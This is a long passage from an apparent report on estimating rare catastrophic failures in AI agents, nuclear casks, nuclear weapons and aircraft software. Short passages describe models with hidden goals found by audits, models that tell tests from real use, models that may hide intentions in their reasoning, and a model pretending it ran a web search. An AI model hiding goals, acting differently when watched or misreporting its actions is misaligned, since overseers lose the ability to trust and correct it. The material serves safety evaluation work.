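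The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were very small, so the errors look less serious in absolute terms, but a forecast of a rare catastrophe would also involve very small probabilities.

To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same instructions. Angell and colleagues avoid this shortcut with importance sampling. They adjust a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect its harmful replies, and weight each reply by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If half the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely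 from the original, the original's probability of harm is one in 10,000. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model.

They also found that innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. One request produced no measurable harm from Qwen2.5-7B, while a paraphrase with the same meaning had a 14% chance of a harmful reply. Their estimates predicted the worst case among prompts they had held back, but this was an easy test. The held-back set was little more than twice as large as the set they forecast from, and because they split the paraphrases at random, nearly every request had versions in both sets.

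The forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight beyond the test data and the test set contains the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined what happens when these assumptions fail. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Their mathematical analysis shows that omitting a rare kind of prompt from the test set lowers the forecast, which makes the system look safer than it is. Leaving the hospital's old laboratory machine out of the tests would have this effect, since scores from emergencies without it contain no information about emergencies with it.

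Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study differences between test prompts and real ones, but they hope developers can draw representative prompts from past use or small trial releases. Schwarzer and Niekum instead propose training the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. But when they left out a safeguard that stopped training from raising the risk, the forecast became more accurate while the model became less safe, with the highest probability of a leak rising from about 11% to over 50%.

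Other researchers define the range of prompts themselves, so they at least know what their probabilities refer to. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate artificial prompts from a fixed mathematical recipe and approach the rare behaviour in stages. If one prompt in ten passes the first severity threshold, and one in ten of those passes the next, four such stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 without tens of thousands of prompts. The researchers applied this method to excessively long and repetitive replies, and some estimates took only 200 prompts. They warn that the results allow comparisons between models but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

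None of these studies checked its forecasts against a released system. OpenAI did, using a simpler method described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of those measured after release. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that its rates would match its predecessor's, but they were better for most behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

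The worst forecast underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which a larger sample would not have fixed. Even a developer with access to millions of real conversations might therefore want a safety margin of a factor of 20 or more. For very rare failures, this method also depends on counting. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

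### Adding what experts already believe

Engineers often have reasons to trust a system before they test it, such as a simple design or a careful development process. In the early 1990s, UK regulators had to decide how much weight to give such reasons when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The target for its emergency shutdown software was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts disagreed about whether the evidence showed the software would meet it. Regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup.

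Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recount this case and recall that some of the reasoning seemed to be that if we are fairly confident of one in 10,000, we can treat one in 1,000 as certain. They worked out when such reasoning is valid. In their method, called conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states a single belief, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic set of detailed beliefs compatible with it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes the result as the weakest support that any permitted prior belief can give to a claim.

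Before testing, the method gives a pessimistic bound. An expert who is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands has to allow for a 1% chance that it always fails, so the bound on the chance of failure at the next demand is about one in 95. After only 50 clean tests, the bound improves to about one in 1,750, because a system that often fails would probably not have passed them. More clean tests can never bring the bound below one in 2,000, because the expert said nothing about lower rates.

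The bound can keep improving if the expert gives some probability that the system has no fault at all. The hospital's approval rule for mass deletions is a possible candidate. Suppose testers send it 500 harmful commands and it blocks them all. Let θ be the expert's prior probability that the rule is fault-free, and let z be the share of harmful commands that it would let through if it had a fault. The chance that the next harmful command gets through is:

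(1 − θ) × z(1 − z)^500 / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − z)^500]

The expert does not know z, so the method uses whichever value makes the result worst. With θ at 50%, this is about one in 390. A bigger hole in the rule would probably have shown up in the tests, and a smaller one would let fewer commands through. The formula then gives these bounds:

| Prior probability of no fault | Worst-case chance that the next harmful command gets through |
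|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 455 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,800 |
| 90% | 1 in 12,700 |

For comparison, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no useful knowledge gives one in 501. A 10% prior gives a slightly worse figure because the conservative method assumes the worst about everything the expert did not specify.

Someone has to supply θ, and nothing in the method prevents an expert under commercial pressure from setting it too high. The method's defenders can reply that it requires only one number, whereas ordinary Bayesian reasoning requires a whole distribution, and that a reviewer can easily check how a lower θ changes the result. In this example, cutting θ from 90% to 50% makes the bound seven times worse.

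The reply works better for simple systems than for complex ones. Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable saying that a very simple, carefully checked program might be perfect than that a complex one has a tiny failure rate. We could plausibly assign a substantial θ to a short approval rule but not to the language model behind the agent, so the method is more useful for the safeguards around a model than for the model itself. But the hospital's safeguard includes a person, who may approve a harmful command without reading it.

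Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior belief is conservative only for a particular claim and statistical model. The bound for the next harmful command does not directly give the chance of getting through the next thousand safely, which has different worst-case beliefs and needs a new calculation. This form of the method also assumes that the tests are independent. Salako and Muhammad report earlier work showing that small departures from independence can change the answer considerably, so 500 commands written from a few templates would not justify the figures in the table.

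### Proving that a failure cannot happen

A proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions, including a one-in-a-trillion command sequence that an attacker might search for. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers of high-stakes AI systems should aim for such guarantees. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

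At the hospital, the world model could list the 40 types of command the agent can issue and what each does to the file server. The specification could be that no patient record disappears without a person's approval. A proof would first establish that all the records exist at the start. It would then show, for each type of command, that if all the records exist before the command, they still exist afterwards unless someone approved a deletion. No sequence of unapproved commands, however long, could then delete a record. The proof needs only 40 checks, even though there are more possible sequences than anyone could test.

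The proof does not depend on how the agent thinks, so it would hold for a careless agent, a malicious one or a thief with a stolen password, as long as every command goes through the rule and the thief cannot forge an approval. This is the main attraction for supporters, because nobody can yet prove such things about the inside of a large language model. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, so an untrusted AI system could write the proof and a small, trusted program could check it.

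*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Andrew Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical events people care about. A proof about the file server is only as good as the description of the server. Dickson argues that many of the most feared harms from AI involve physical and biological systems far too complex to model in the necessary detail, and that people would also need accurate measurements of those systems' initial states. Someone would have to keep inspecting the real equipment to confirm that it still matched the model.

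The old laboratory machine illustrates the objection. The agent restarts a server, which the proof allows because no record disappears, and the laboratory machine crashes. The proof is still correct, but staff lose a morning's blood results because the world model left out the machine and the specification covered only records.

Supporters of the approach accept that the world model may be imperfect. They can make it pessimistic enough to allow for anything an unfamiliar machine might do. They can also have software compare events with the model's predictions and hand control to a person when the two differ. Both replies have some force, but they also have drawbacks. If the model assumes that any command might crash the laboratory machine, the proof will rule out restarting any server connected to that machine, and the hospital bought the agent partly to restart servers. The monitoring software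 helps only if somebody can still undo the damage when it raises the alarm.

The disagreement is therefore largely about which harms have a boundary that people can describe. A computer's file permissions have one because designers wrote the rules the computer follows. Advice that persuades a patient to stop taking medicine does not, because no one has a mathematical model of how patients respond to advice. Proof could replace much of the testing for harms with a describable boundary, but the hospital would still have to support the claim that the world model leaves out nothing important by looking for omissions and failing to find any.

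A proof can be useful evidence even if its assumptions are imperfect. Bishop and colleagues mention formal verification as one reason an expert might believe that a simple program has no faults. If a proof led the hospital's expert to raise θ from 50% to 90%, the same 500 clean tests would support the much stronger bound in the table.

### Looking inside the model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has those numbers can record every step of the model's calculations. Researchers look for patterns in these steps that correspond to an ability or an aim. If they could show that a model contains nothing that would lead it to attack a hospital, they would not need to wait and see whether it attacks one.

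So far, inspection has been better at finding things than at ruling them out. To build their unsafe versions, Angell and colleagues compared a model's average internal activity on safe and unsafe examples. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and pushing the model's activity along it makes harmful replies more likely. The models in their study seldom gave a harmful reply on the first attempt, but they could still write one after safety training. A developer who saw only the refusals might have wrongly concluded that the ability was gone.

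Inspection can also help find hidden goals. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. The successful teams also studied the training data and the model's behaviour, so their success was not due to inspection alone.

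If a similar team examines the hospital's agent and finds nothing, that is another negative result, and as with red teams, its value depends on the detection rate. Three successes in three attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 37%. This calculation treats the attempts as independent trials, which is generous because all three teams examined the same model, whose goal had been put there by people rather than arising by accident.

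Supporters of inspection can reply that internal activity is harder to fake than behaviour. A model that recognises a test can easily give a harmless answer, but it still has to do the calculations that lead it to choose that answer. This is a good reason to combine inspection with testing, but researchers may not recognise the relevant calculations, which may be spread over many parts of the model or take a form nobody has thought to look for.

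The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is the easiest evidence of this kind to read. OpenAI's graders used it to detect deception and other misaligned behaviour in the deployment forecasts. When Williams and colleagues withheld it, the average error for such behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. They warn that future models may write less legible reasoning, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions. Finding no sign of misbehaviour in the reasoning would then be weaker evidence of safety than it is now.

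The hospital can estimate how much a clean inspection should lower its suspicion that the agent has a hidden aim. Suppose the suspicion starts at 10% and inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they detect 90% of hidden aims, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to about 1%. If they detect only 37%, the suspicion falls to about 6.5%.

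## Accident tests for nuclear fuel casks and nuclear weapons

Regulators have certified some very dangerous objects after a handful of staged accidents. The clearest example is the cask, a thick-walled metal container for moving spent fuel, the highly radioactive uranium removed from a reactor. By the rule of three, a few tests without a failure cannot show that failures are rare, so the regulators must be relying on more than the number of tests. Designers of nuclear weapons also had few tests, with much higher stakes, and they found a different way to establish safety.

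### Dropping, piercing and burning a cask

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves cask designs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Package, Special Form, and LSA-III Tests*, an applicant has to establish what the following accident would do to the cask, in this order:

1. It falls 9 metres onto a flat surface that hardly gives way at all.
2. It falls 1 metre onto the end of an upright steel bar 15 centimetres across.
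3. A fuel fire with an average flame temperature of at least 800°C surrounds it for 30 minutes.
4. It lies under at least 0.9 metres of water, unless the applicant has already assumed that water gets in.

A separate, undamaged cask also has to withstand the water pressure at a depth of 15 metres.

Damage accumulates across the tests, so the cask enters the fire already dented by both drops. After the fire, nobody may cool it or put out any part that is still burning. For each drop, the applicant must choose the position likely to cause the most damage. For the air temperature before and after the tests, the applicant must use whichever value from −29°C to 38°C is worst for the part in question, since cold makes some steels brittle and heat raises the pressure inside the cask.

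The applicant also knows in advance what counts as passing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Package Approval Standards*, the damaged cask may leak only a small, stated amount of radioactive material in a week. The radiation one metre from its surface may not exceed 10 millisieverts an hour, a rate that delivers about three years' worth of natural background radiation in one hour. The fuel must be unable to start a chain reaction, even if it has shifted into the worst credible arrangement.

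Much of the severity of a 9-metre drop test comes from the unyielding surface the cask lands on. The cask hits it at about 48 km/h, well below motorway speed, but the surface absorbs almost none of the energy, so the cask has to absorb nearly all of it. In a real crash, the soil, concrete or other vehicle crumples and absorbs part of the energy.

Applicants can test a specimen or a scale model instead of wrecking a full-size cask, or use another method that the NRC accepts. A half-size model made of the same materials has an eighth of the weight. Dropped from the same 9 metres, it lands at the same speed with an eighth of the energy, and it has an eighth of the metal to absorb that energy. Each cubic centimetre of metal therefore absorbs about as much energy as in the full-size cask, and the dents are half as large. In a fire, the half-size model heats up faster than the full-size cask because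 it has a quarter of the surface but only an eighth of the metal, so engineers have to calculate how the real cask would behave.

Engineers often calculate how a cask would respond to an accident using finite element analysis, in which a computer divides the cask into thousands of small blocks and works out how each one pushes on its neighbours or passes heat to them. This is possible because engineers can measure how steel bends and conducts heat, and steel behaves the same way in every cask.

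The rules are stricter for plutonium that travels by air. The applicant must physically test the package rather than rely on calculation alone. The package first hits an unyielding surface at 129 metres a second, with about 94 times as much energy per kilogram as in the 9-metre drop. The testers then crush it under a load of 31,800 kilograms, strike it with a steel probe or drop it onto one, and hit it twice with a steel beam that has fallen at least 46 metres. Finally, they burn it in an aviation-fuel fire for an hour and submerge it.

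The applicant must also show that the package would still pass if the testers left out one or more steps of this sequence, because damage from one test can occasionally help the package survive a later one. For example, the crushing load might jam a loose lid shut, so that the package survives a fire that would otherwise have opened it. Even for a steel container, regulators do not assume that passing a harsher sequence means passing a milder one.

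### Checking the tests against real accidents

Passing the tests shows that a cask is safe in transit only if real accidents are no worse than the tests, or if the cask can withstand more than they require. The NRC's *Spent Fuel Transportation Risk Assessment* (2014) was the fourth study of whether the rules are strict enough. The first, in 1977, found the risk acceptable. The second, known as the Modal Study, compared the forces and heat casks would experience in real road and rail accidents with those in the regulatory tests. According to an earlier NRC draft, the Modal Study and its successor used more realistic estimates than the 1977 study, and the calculated risk fell each time.

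By 2014 the estimated risk had fallen a long way. The NRC estimates that if a shipment of spent fuel has an accident, the chance that it will release radioactive material is about one in a billion. Only rail casks without a welded inner canister would release any, and only in exceptionally severe accidents. The most exposed person would receive less than 2 sieverts, a dose the NRC does not expect to cause a rapid death.

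Nobody has observed the three billion accidents that the rule of three would require for such a figure. *Spent Fuel Transportation Risk Assessment*, by Weiner and Ammerman, describes how analysts at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons and engineering laboratory, calculated the probabilities by multiplying the chance that a vehicle has an accident by the chance that an accident is of a particular type. Transport records can supply the first number, but the second also depends on how a cask responds to accidents that no cask has ever had, so the analysts used computer models. A 2011 draft of the NRC study includes simulations of a cask hitting an unyielding surface at 193 km/h, a locomotive running into a cask at 129 km/h, and fires lasting three hours. The 193 km/h impact has about 16 times the energy of the regulatory drop.

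The estimated accident risk in 2014 was about 100,000 times lower than in 1977, although the rules had hardly changed. The NRC attributes the fall to better tools, better data and less uncertainty. A revision that large is a good reason to treat "one in a billion" as a rough figure. But the safety case for the casks does not depend on that figure, because the NRC had already judged the risk acceptable using the pessimistic estimates of 1977. The developer of the hospital agent could make the same argument if the agent's estimated risk was still acceptable under assumptions known to be too harsh.

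The NRC was assessing its own rules, so outside reviews are useful. In 2006, a US National Academies committee reported that it saw no fundamental technical barrier to transporting spent fuel safely. It wanted more analysis of very long fires, which a 30-minute test does not cover. It also supported full-scale testing, but not testing casks to destruction. The NRC had planned to crash and burn a full-size rail cask, but its 2014 study relied on computer models of the casks.

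### Setting off a weapon at one point

Nuclear weapons contain ordinary high explosive around a core of nuclear material. When the weapon is used, the explosive goes off evenly and squeezes the core, which starts the nuclear explosion. In a crash or a fire, the explosive might instead go off from a single point. Designers want this to squeeze the core too unevenly to cause a nuclear explosion, a property called one-point safety.

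*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the House Armed Services Committee's report from an expert panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, gives the official criterion, which dates from 1968. If the explosive detonates from any one point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than that of 4 pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The design of the nuclear parts must ensure this without an added safety device.

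Weapons designers began testing for this property in 1955. In a series called Project 56, they set off the explosive in four devices at the Nevada Test Site in the way an accident might, under conditions chosen to make a nuclear reaction more likely. Any nuclear yield counted as a failure. The first three tests, in November 1955, produced none. The fourth, in January 1956, produced a yield equivalent to about 10 tonnes of TNT, about 5,500 times the limit that officials later set. The four explosions also scattered plutonium over more than 3.6 square kilometres of desert.

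The third and fourth tests used the same component of the same weapon type, but the conditions in the fourth were harsher, so the clean result in November did not predict the failure in January. The failure was probably the most useful of the four results, because it showed the designers roughly where the safety margin ended. Three clean tests alone would leave an upper confidence bound of 63% on the chance of failure, far above one in a million. Confidence in such a small number has to come mainly from calculations of how the explosive and the core behave, with tests used to check the calculations.

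### One in a million, given the accident

One-point safety concerns what happens after the explosive goes off in the wrong way. An accident could also send an electrical signal through the weapon's firing circuit, which would set off the explosive as designed.

In the 1960s, agencies could not agree on how to state a limit on the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident. Weaver recounts in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that some calculated the chance of an explosion assuming an accident had happened, while others multiplied in the chance of the accident. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Carl Walske, a senior Department of Defense official, settled the matter in a March 1968 letter, quoted in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012). The letter sets two limits, both of which apply before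 the weapon receives its prearm signal, a preliminary step towards firing.

| Conditions | Highest permitted probability of a premature nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal: expected storage, handling and operation, in which the weapon should remain fully reliable | 1 in 1,000,000,000 per weapon lifetime |
| Abnormal: conditions such as a crash or fire, in which the weapon may stop working | 1 in 1,000,000 per weapon for each exposure or accident |

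The second limit applies once an accident has happened, so a designer cannot meet it by arguing that crashes are rare. It also allows the weapon to break, as long as it breaks safely.

Wolfgang, a Sandia engineer, says a failure rate of one in a million is almost impossible to verify by testing. He estimates that this would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than a factory would ever make for the weapons. By the rule of three, it would take three million parts.

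The accident record is too small to show that weapons meet Walske's limit. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, counts 32 US accidents in which conventional explosive detonated or burned, or radioactive material escaped. None led to even a partial nuclear detonation. If each accident counts as one independent trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a nuclear detonation per accident is about 9%, or some 90,000 times Walske's limit. Even this bound is too favorable, because in the earliest accidents crews kept the nuclear core separate until shortly before use, so a nuclear detonation was hardly possible.

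One of the 32 accidents shows how little the absence of a detonation can reveal about safety. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. Weaver reports that one had four safety mechanisms, and that the break-up and the fall damaged or activated three. Only the fourth, a switch still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosive. This type of switch was not especially trustworthy, since staff had found it already enabled on weapons that had flown, because of shorted wires or human error. A count of detonations does not distinguish Goldsboro from an accident in which all four mechanisms held.

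### Safety without a list of accidents

Sandia's safety group decided in the late 1960s that engineers could not rely on listing accidents like Goldsboro and designing for each one, because the list would never be long enough. Donnell explains that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity can occur in one accident, at the same time or in the worst possible order. In 1964, for instance, a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. Its five weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination Wolfgang says their designers had not anticipated.

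Some accidents also resemble normal use. Certain safety devices sensed the acceleration or air pressure that a weapon encounters on its way to a target. A bomb that fell out of a disintegrating aircraft would encounter much the same conditions, so the device might respond as though the crew had dropped the bomb on purpose.

The group's experiments also showed that engineers had been wrong about how parts fail. They had assumed, without technical evidence, that soldered joints would come apart in an accident or that a short circuit would turn the weapon into a dud. In the experiments, circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead came into contact, and impacts forced switches closed. The group displayed its charred specimens to managers and visiting officials in a "burned board room."

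Donnell concludes that it is impossible to "test in" safety. Destructive tests are very expensive, and suitable facilities do not exist for all the conditions. Even if they did, he argues, no number of tests would be enough, because too much would remain uncertain about the accidents that might happen. Sandia instead adopted three design principles:

- **Isolation:** A barrier keeps electricity and other dangerous energy away from the parts that set off the weapon. The way through the barrier is a switch called a strong link.
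- **Incompatibility:** The strong link opens only for a complex signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate. The weapon does not store the signal until the crew deliberately arms it, and a wrong signal locks the switch permanently.
- **Inoperability:** A part that the weapon needs in order to work, called a weak link, fails for good before the barrier or the strong link does.

Wolfgang compares the weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which gives way long before the steel head begins to melt. Suppose a weak link fails at 250°C and the barrier holds until 800°C (both figures are invented). If both parts heat up together, any fire hot enough to breach the barrier has already disabled the weapon, so the designer does not need to know what started the fire or how long it burned. The designer needs evidence only about the order in which the parts fail, which testers can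 measure on individual parts in a laboratory. The designers put the strong links and the weak link in the same surroundings because the order could change if one part stayed cooler than the other.

The designers also use more than one safety subsystem. If two subsystems each fail in one accident out of 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail in one accident out of a million. Testers would then need about 3,000 failure-free tests of each subsystem to support its one-in-1,000 failure rate at 95% confidence, instead of three million tests of the whole system. This reduction in testing depends entirely on independence. If 1 in 100 of the first subsystem's failures has a cause that also makes the second fail, both will fail in roughly one accident out of 100,000, which is ten times too often. Weaver acknowledges that independence becomes harder to achieve as a system grows more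 complex.

Weaver nevertheless holds that a properly built system of this kind meets Walske's limits in any type of accident. This seems too strong. A weak link that melts gives no protection in an accident that crushes the barrier without heating it, and he describes weak links for impact and crushing as encouraged rather than universal. The designers still need a list, but they have replaced a list of accidents, which has no obvious end, with a much shorter list of the ways energy can reach a detonator. The shorter list is easier to check, but someone could still leave an item off it. Donnell, also at Sandia, is more cautious and accepts that some aspects of a design never reach the perfection that the term "assured safety" implies.

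### Weapons that did not meet the standard

The Drell panel examined the US stockpile in 1990, 22 years after Walske's letter. It concluded that most of the weapons would have to be modified or retired to meet the safety criteria. Only 52% had the system of strong and weak links that Sandia had developed in 1972, and the rest were waiting for retirement or modernisation. Some weapons had too little data for a credible safety analysis.

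Having a written limit did not ensure that weapons failing it were withdrawn. Starting in 1974, engineers and officials warned that a fire on a bomber carrying SRAM-A missiles on alert could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. The Air Force kept many of these missiles on alert or in the active stockpile until 1990. The Secretary of Defense took them off the alert bombers that June, after the concerns had become public.

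The panel also reported that new calculations had overturned some of the old safety estimates. Until the late 1980s, computers were too slow to model a developing nuclear explosion in three dimensions, so designers had used two. Faster machines made realistic calculations possible, and these showed that the older models were inadequate and in some cases misleading. The risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than anyone had believed for some warheads already in the stockpile, although the weapons had not changed and no accident had occurred.

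Better models therefore lowered the estimated risk for casks and raised it for some warheads. Engineers can know the underlying physics and still get the estimate wrong by simplifying too much. The direction of the error matters more than its size. The cask analysts had started with assumptions that exaggerated the danger, while the two-dimensional weapon models had sometimes understated it.

The panel told the House Armed Services Committee, more bluntly than Weaver, that it is physically impossible to confirm the one-in-a-million limit for every contingency, although experiments and critical reviews can increase confidence that a weapon meets it. The panel therefore wanted designers to find and remove the largest sources of risk, for example by using explosives that are much harder to set off by accident. It also recommended permanent red teams that included no one from the weapon's design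 team and could go directly to senior officials if the two sides could not agree.

The panel added that, in disputes, officials should require proof that a weapon is safe and not settle for a lack of evidence that it is unsafe. Neither the 32 accidents without a nuclear detonation nor the hospital agent's 500 clean emergencies would have met that standard.

### When one severe test covers milder cases

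A single cask test can cover thousands of different accidents largely because accidents can be ranked by severity. A cask that survives a 9-metre drop will also survive a 5-metre drop onto the same surface in the same position. But a drop on its side does not cover a drop on its corner, a test of a warm cask does not cover a cold one, and half an hour at 800°C does not cover three hours. Engineers can list these exceptions because they understand why casks fail, and the regulations address several of them by requiring tests in the worst position and at the worst temperature.

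Nobody has a comparable scale for an AI model. The hospital agent might recognize that a network-wide outage is serious and ask a person for help, but then delete patient records during a routine task like clearing a full disk. Angell and colleagues found that wording also matters, and no tester would think to rank two paraphrases of the same request by severity.

Elicitation, in which testers give a model hints, extra tools and plenty of time, comes closest to a scale of this kind. A model that fails a task with this help will usually fail without it. But testers cannot tell when they have reached the top of the scale, as GPT-4 Turbo's low first score on software flaws showed.

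The severity scale is based on physics. Engineers who have tested a cask at one speed can calculate what will happen at another, and if a test disagrees with the calculation, they know they have misunderstood something. AI developers know every calculation a model performs, but they have no theory for predicting its answers to one set of prompts from its answers to another. Jones and colleagues tried to make such predictions statistically, but some of their forecasts were far off. A cask also responds to a test exactly as it would to a crash, whereas some models can distinguish a test from real use.

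Casks and weapons have fixed designs too, so a test on one specimen is evidence about the others. This evidence can be stronger for an AI model, because every copy contains exactly the same numbers, while two casks built from the same drawings may differ in their welds. But the hospital's agent also includes a harness, a set of instructions and connections to other machines, any of which may change within a week. Weapons laboratories closely control changes to safety-critical parts and keep testing samples from the stockpile throughout a weapon's life. A hospital could similarly freeze the whole system and repeat the tests after every change, but it would have to wait longer for each improvement.

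An AI model therefore lacks the predictive theory and the severity scale, and it has a fixed design only if its operators keep everything around it unchanged. This is a strong reason to doubt that a few severe accident scenarios could certify the hospital agent the way a few severe tests certify a cask.

The weapons designers' approach may transfer better, because it does not require anyone to predict how the dangerous part will behave. For isolation, the hospital could keep its backups on a system that the agent's password does not unlock. For incompatibility, it could require a physical key for mass deletion, since an agent that can type anything could imitate a typed approval. The key would protect less well against a thief than against an accident. The Drell panel likewise treated unauthorised use of a weapon as a separate problem from safety.

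Inoperability is harder to copy because stopping an agent can cause harm, while a weapon that has become a dud is safe. The hospital could have the agent's access switch off automatically at the first sign of unusual activity, but if that happened halfway through restoring a server, doctors might be left without the records they need. The hospital would first have to find a point where the agent could stop safely, and in some emergencies there may not be one.

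## Certifying aircraft software, automated vehicles and medicines

Aircraft makers have worked for decades towards a safety target that they cannot confirm by test flights. Makers of industrial controls, driverless cars and medicines must also satisfy regulators about harms too rare to measure in any affordable trial. The regulators accept different kinds of evidence instead, and accidents after approval have exposed weaknesses in most of these kinds.

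### One failure in a billion flight hours

In the United States, a failure in an airliner's systems counts as catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) that no single fault may cause such a failure, and that the failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects one in the working life of all the aircraft of that type. This means an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

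British regulators arrived at the one-in-a-billion limit in the 1960s, when they were certifying Concorde. Severe accidents then happened about once in a million flight hours, and the regulators estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They set a limit of one in 10 million hours for all such faults together. Checking every fault against a shared limit was impractical, so they assumed an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of one in a billion. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failures, each exactly at the limit, the total would be back at one in a million.

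By the rule of three, testing the limit would take three billion hours without a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the number of commercial jets in service as 27,012. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the whole fleet would need 37 years to fly three billion hours. A single type would need longer, because it makes up only part of the fleet.

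Manufacturers therefore calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts. Suppose the main part fails once in a million hours, and its backup has an undetected fault no more than a thousandth of the time. Both will then be out of action together at most about once in a billion hours. Engineers can support the figure for the main part by running many copies on test benches for a total of three million hours without a failure. As with the safety subsystems of a nuclear weapon, multiplying the two figures is valid only if the failures are independent.

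The FAA does not accept calculated probabilities on their own. A calculated failure probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and the agency says its probability figures are not accident-rate goals. The rule that no single fault may bring down an aircraft requires almost no calculation. Engineers have to assume that any one part will fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft survives.

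For some equipment, the agency does not ask for a probability. Evacuations vary so much that the agency could not define scenarios for showing that certain emergency equipment meets the limit, so it requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. Regulators with decades of accident reports could not define suitable scenarios for evacuating an aircraft, so the developer of the hospital agent should probably not expect 500 simulations to cover everything that can go wrong on a hospital network.

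### Why software has a level and not a rate

These calculations suit parts that wear out, which software does not do. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so running it on a second computer gives no protection against them. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which even independently written programs failed on the same tests much more often than expected. If the hospital used a second copy of the agent's model to check the first copy's commands, it would have even less reason to assume that the two would fail independently.

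Engineers once dealt with design mistakes by testing a system exhaustively. The FAA still allows this for simple systems, but accepts that nobody can list all the states of a complex one or run all the tests. Developers of complex systems may instead use "development assurance". They write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. This work has to be more rigorous when a failure would have worse consequences.

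The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* describes the standard's guidance as objectives, activities for meeting them, and descriptions of the evidence that they have been met. The standard has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the program lowers a flap only when the aircraft is slow and the pilot has moved a lever, the tests must show that changing either condition alone can change whether the flap lowers.

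None of this yields a failure rate. DO-178C warns, in a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The developers of a Level A program did the most rigorous work the standard describes, but nobody has established that the program fails less than once in a billion hours.

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that the link between a good process and a good program is too weak for the process to count as evidence that the program is dependable. It warns that even an organisation with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software.

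Daniels and Tudor reply that, in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service had been destroyed because software developed to DO-178C or its predecessor failed to implement its requirements correctly. This record is impressive evidence that the process achieves its aim. It is weaker evidence about the process alone, since pilots and backup systems also prevent software errors from causing crashes. It also excludes accidents caused by unsafe requirements. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, partly because its software delayed the braking devices until both main landing-gear legs carried weight, as its requirements specified.

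The process would be hard to apply to the hospital agent's model. Reviewers of aircraft software can trace each part of a program to the requirement it satisfies, but nobody wrote the numbers inside a language model to satisfy a requirement. The approval rule for mass deletions is ordinary software, so its developer could apply the process to it.

### What the 737 MAX assessment took for granted

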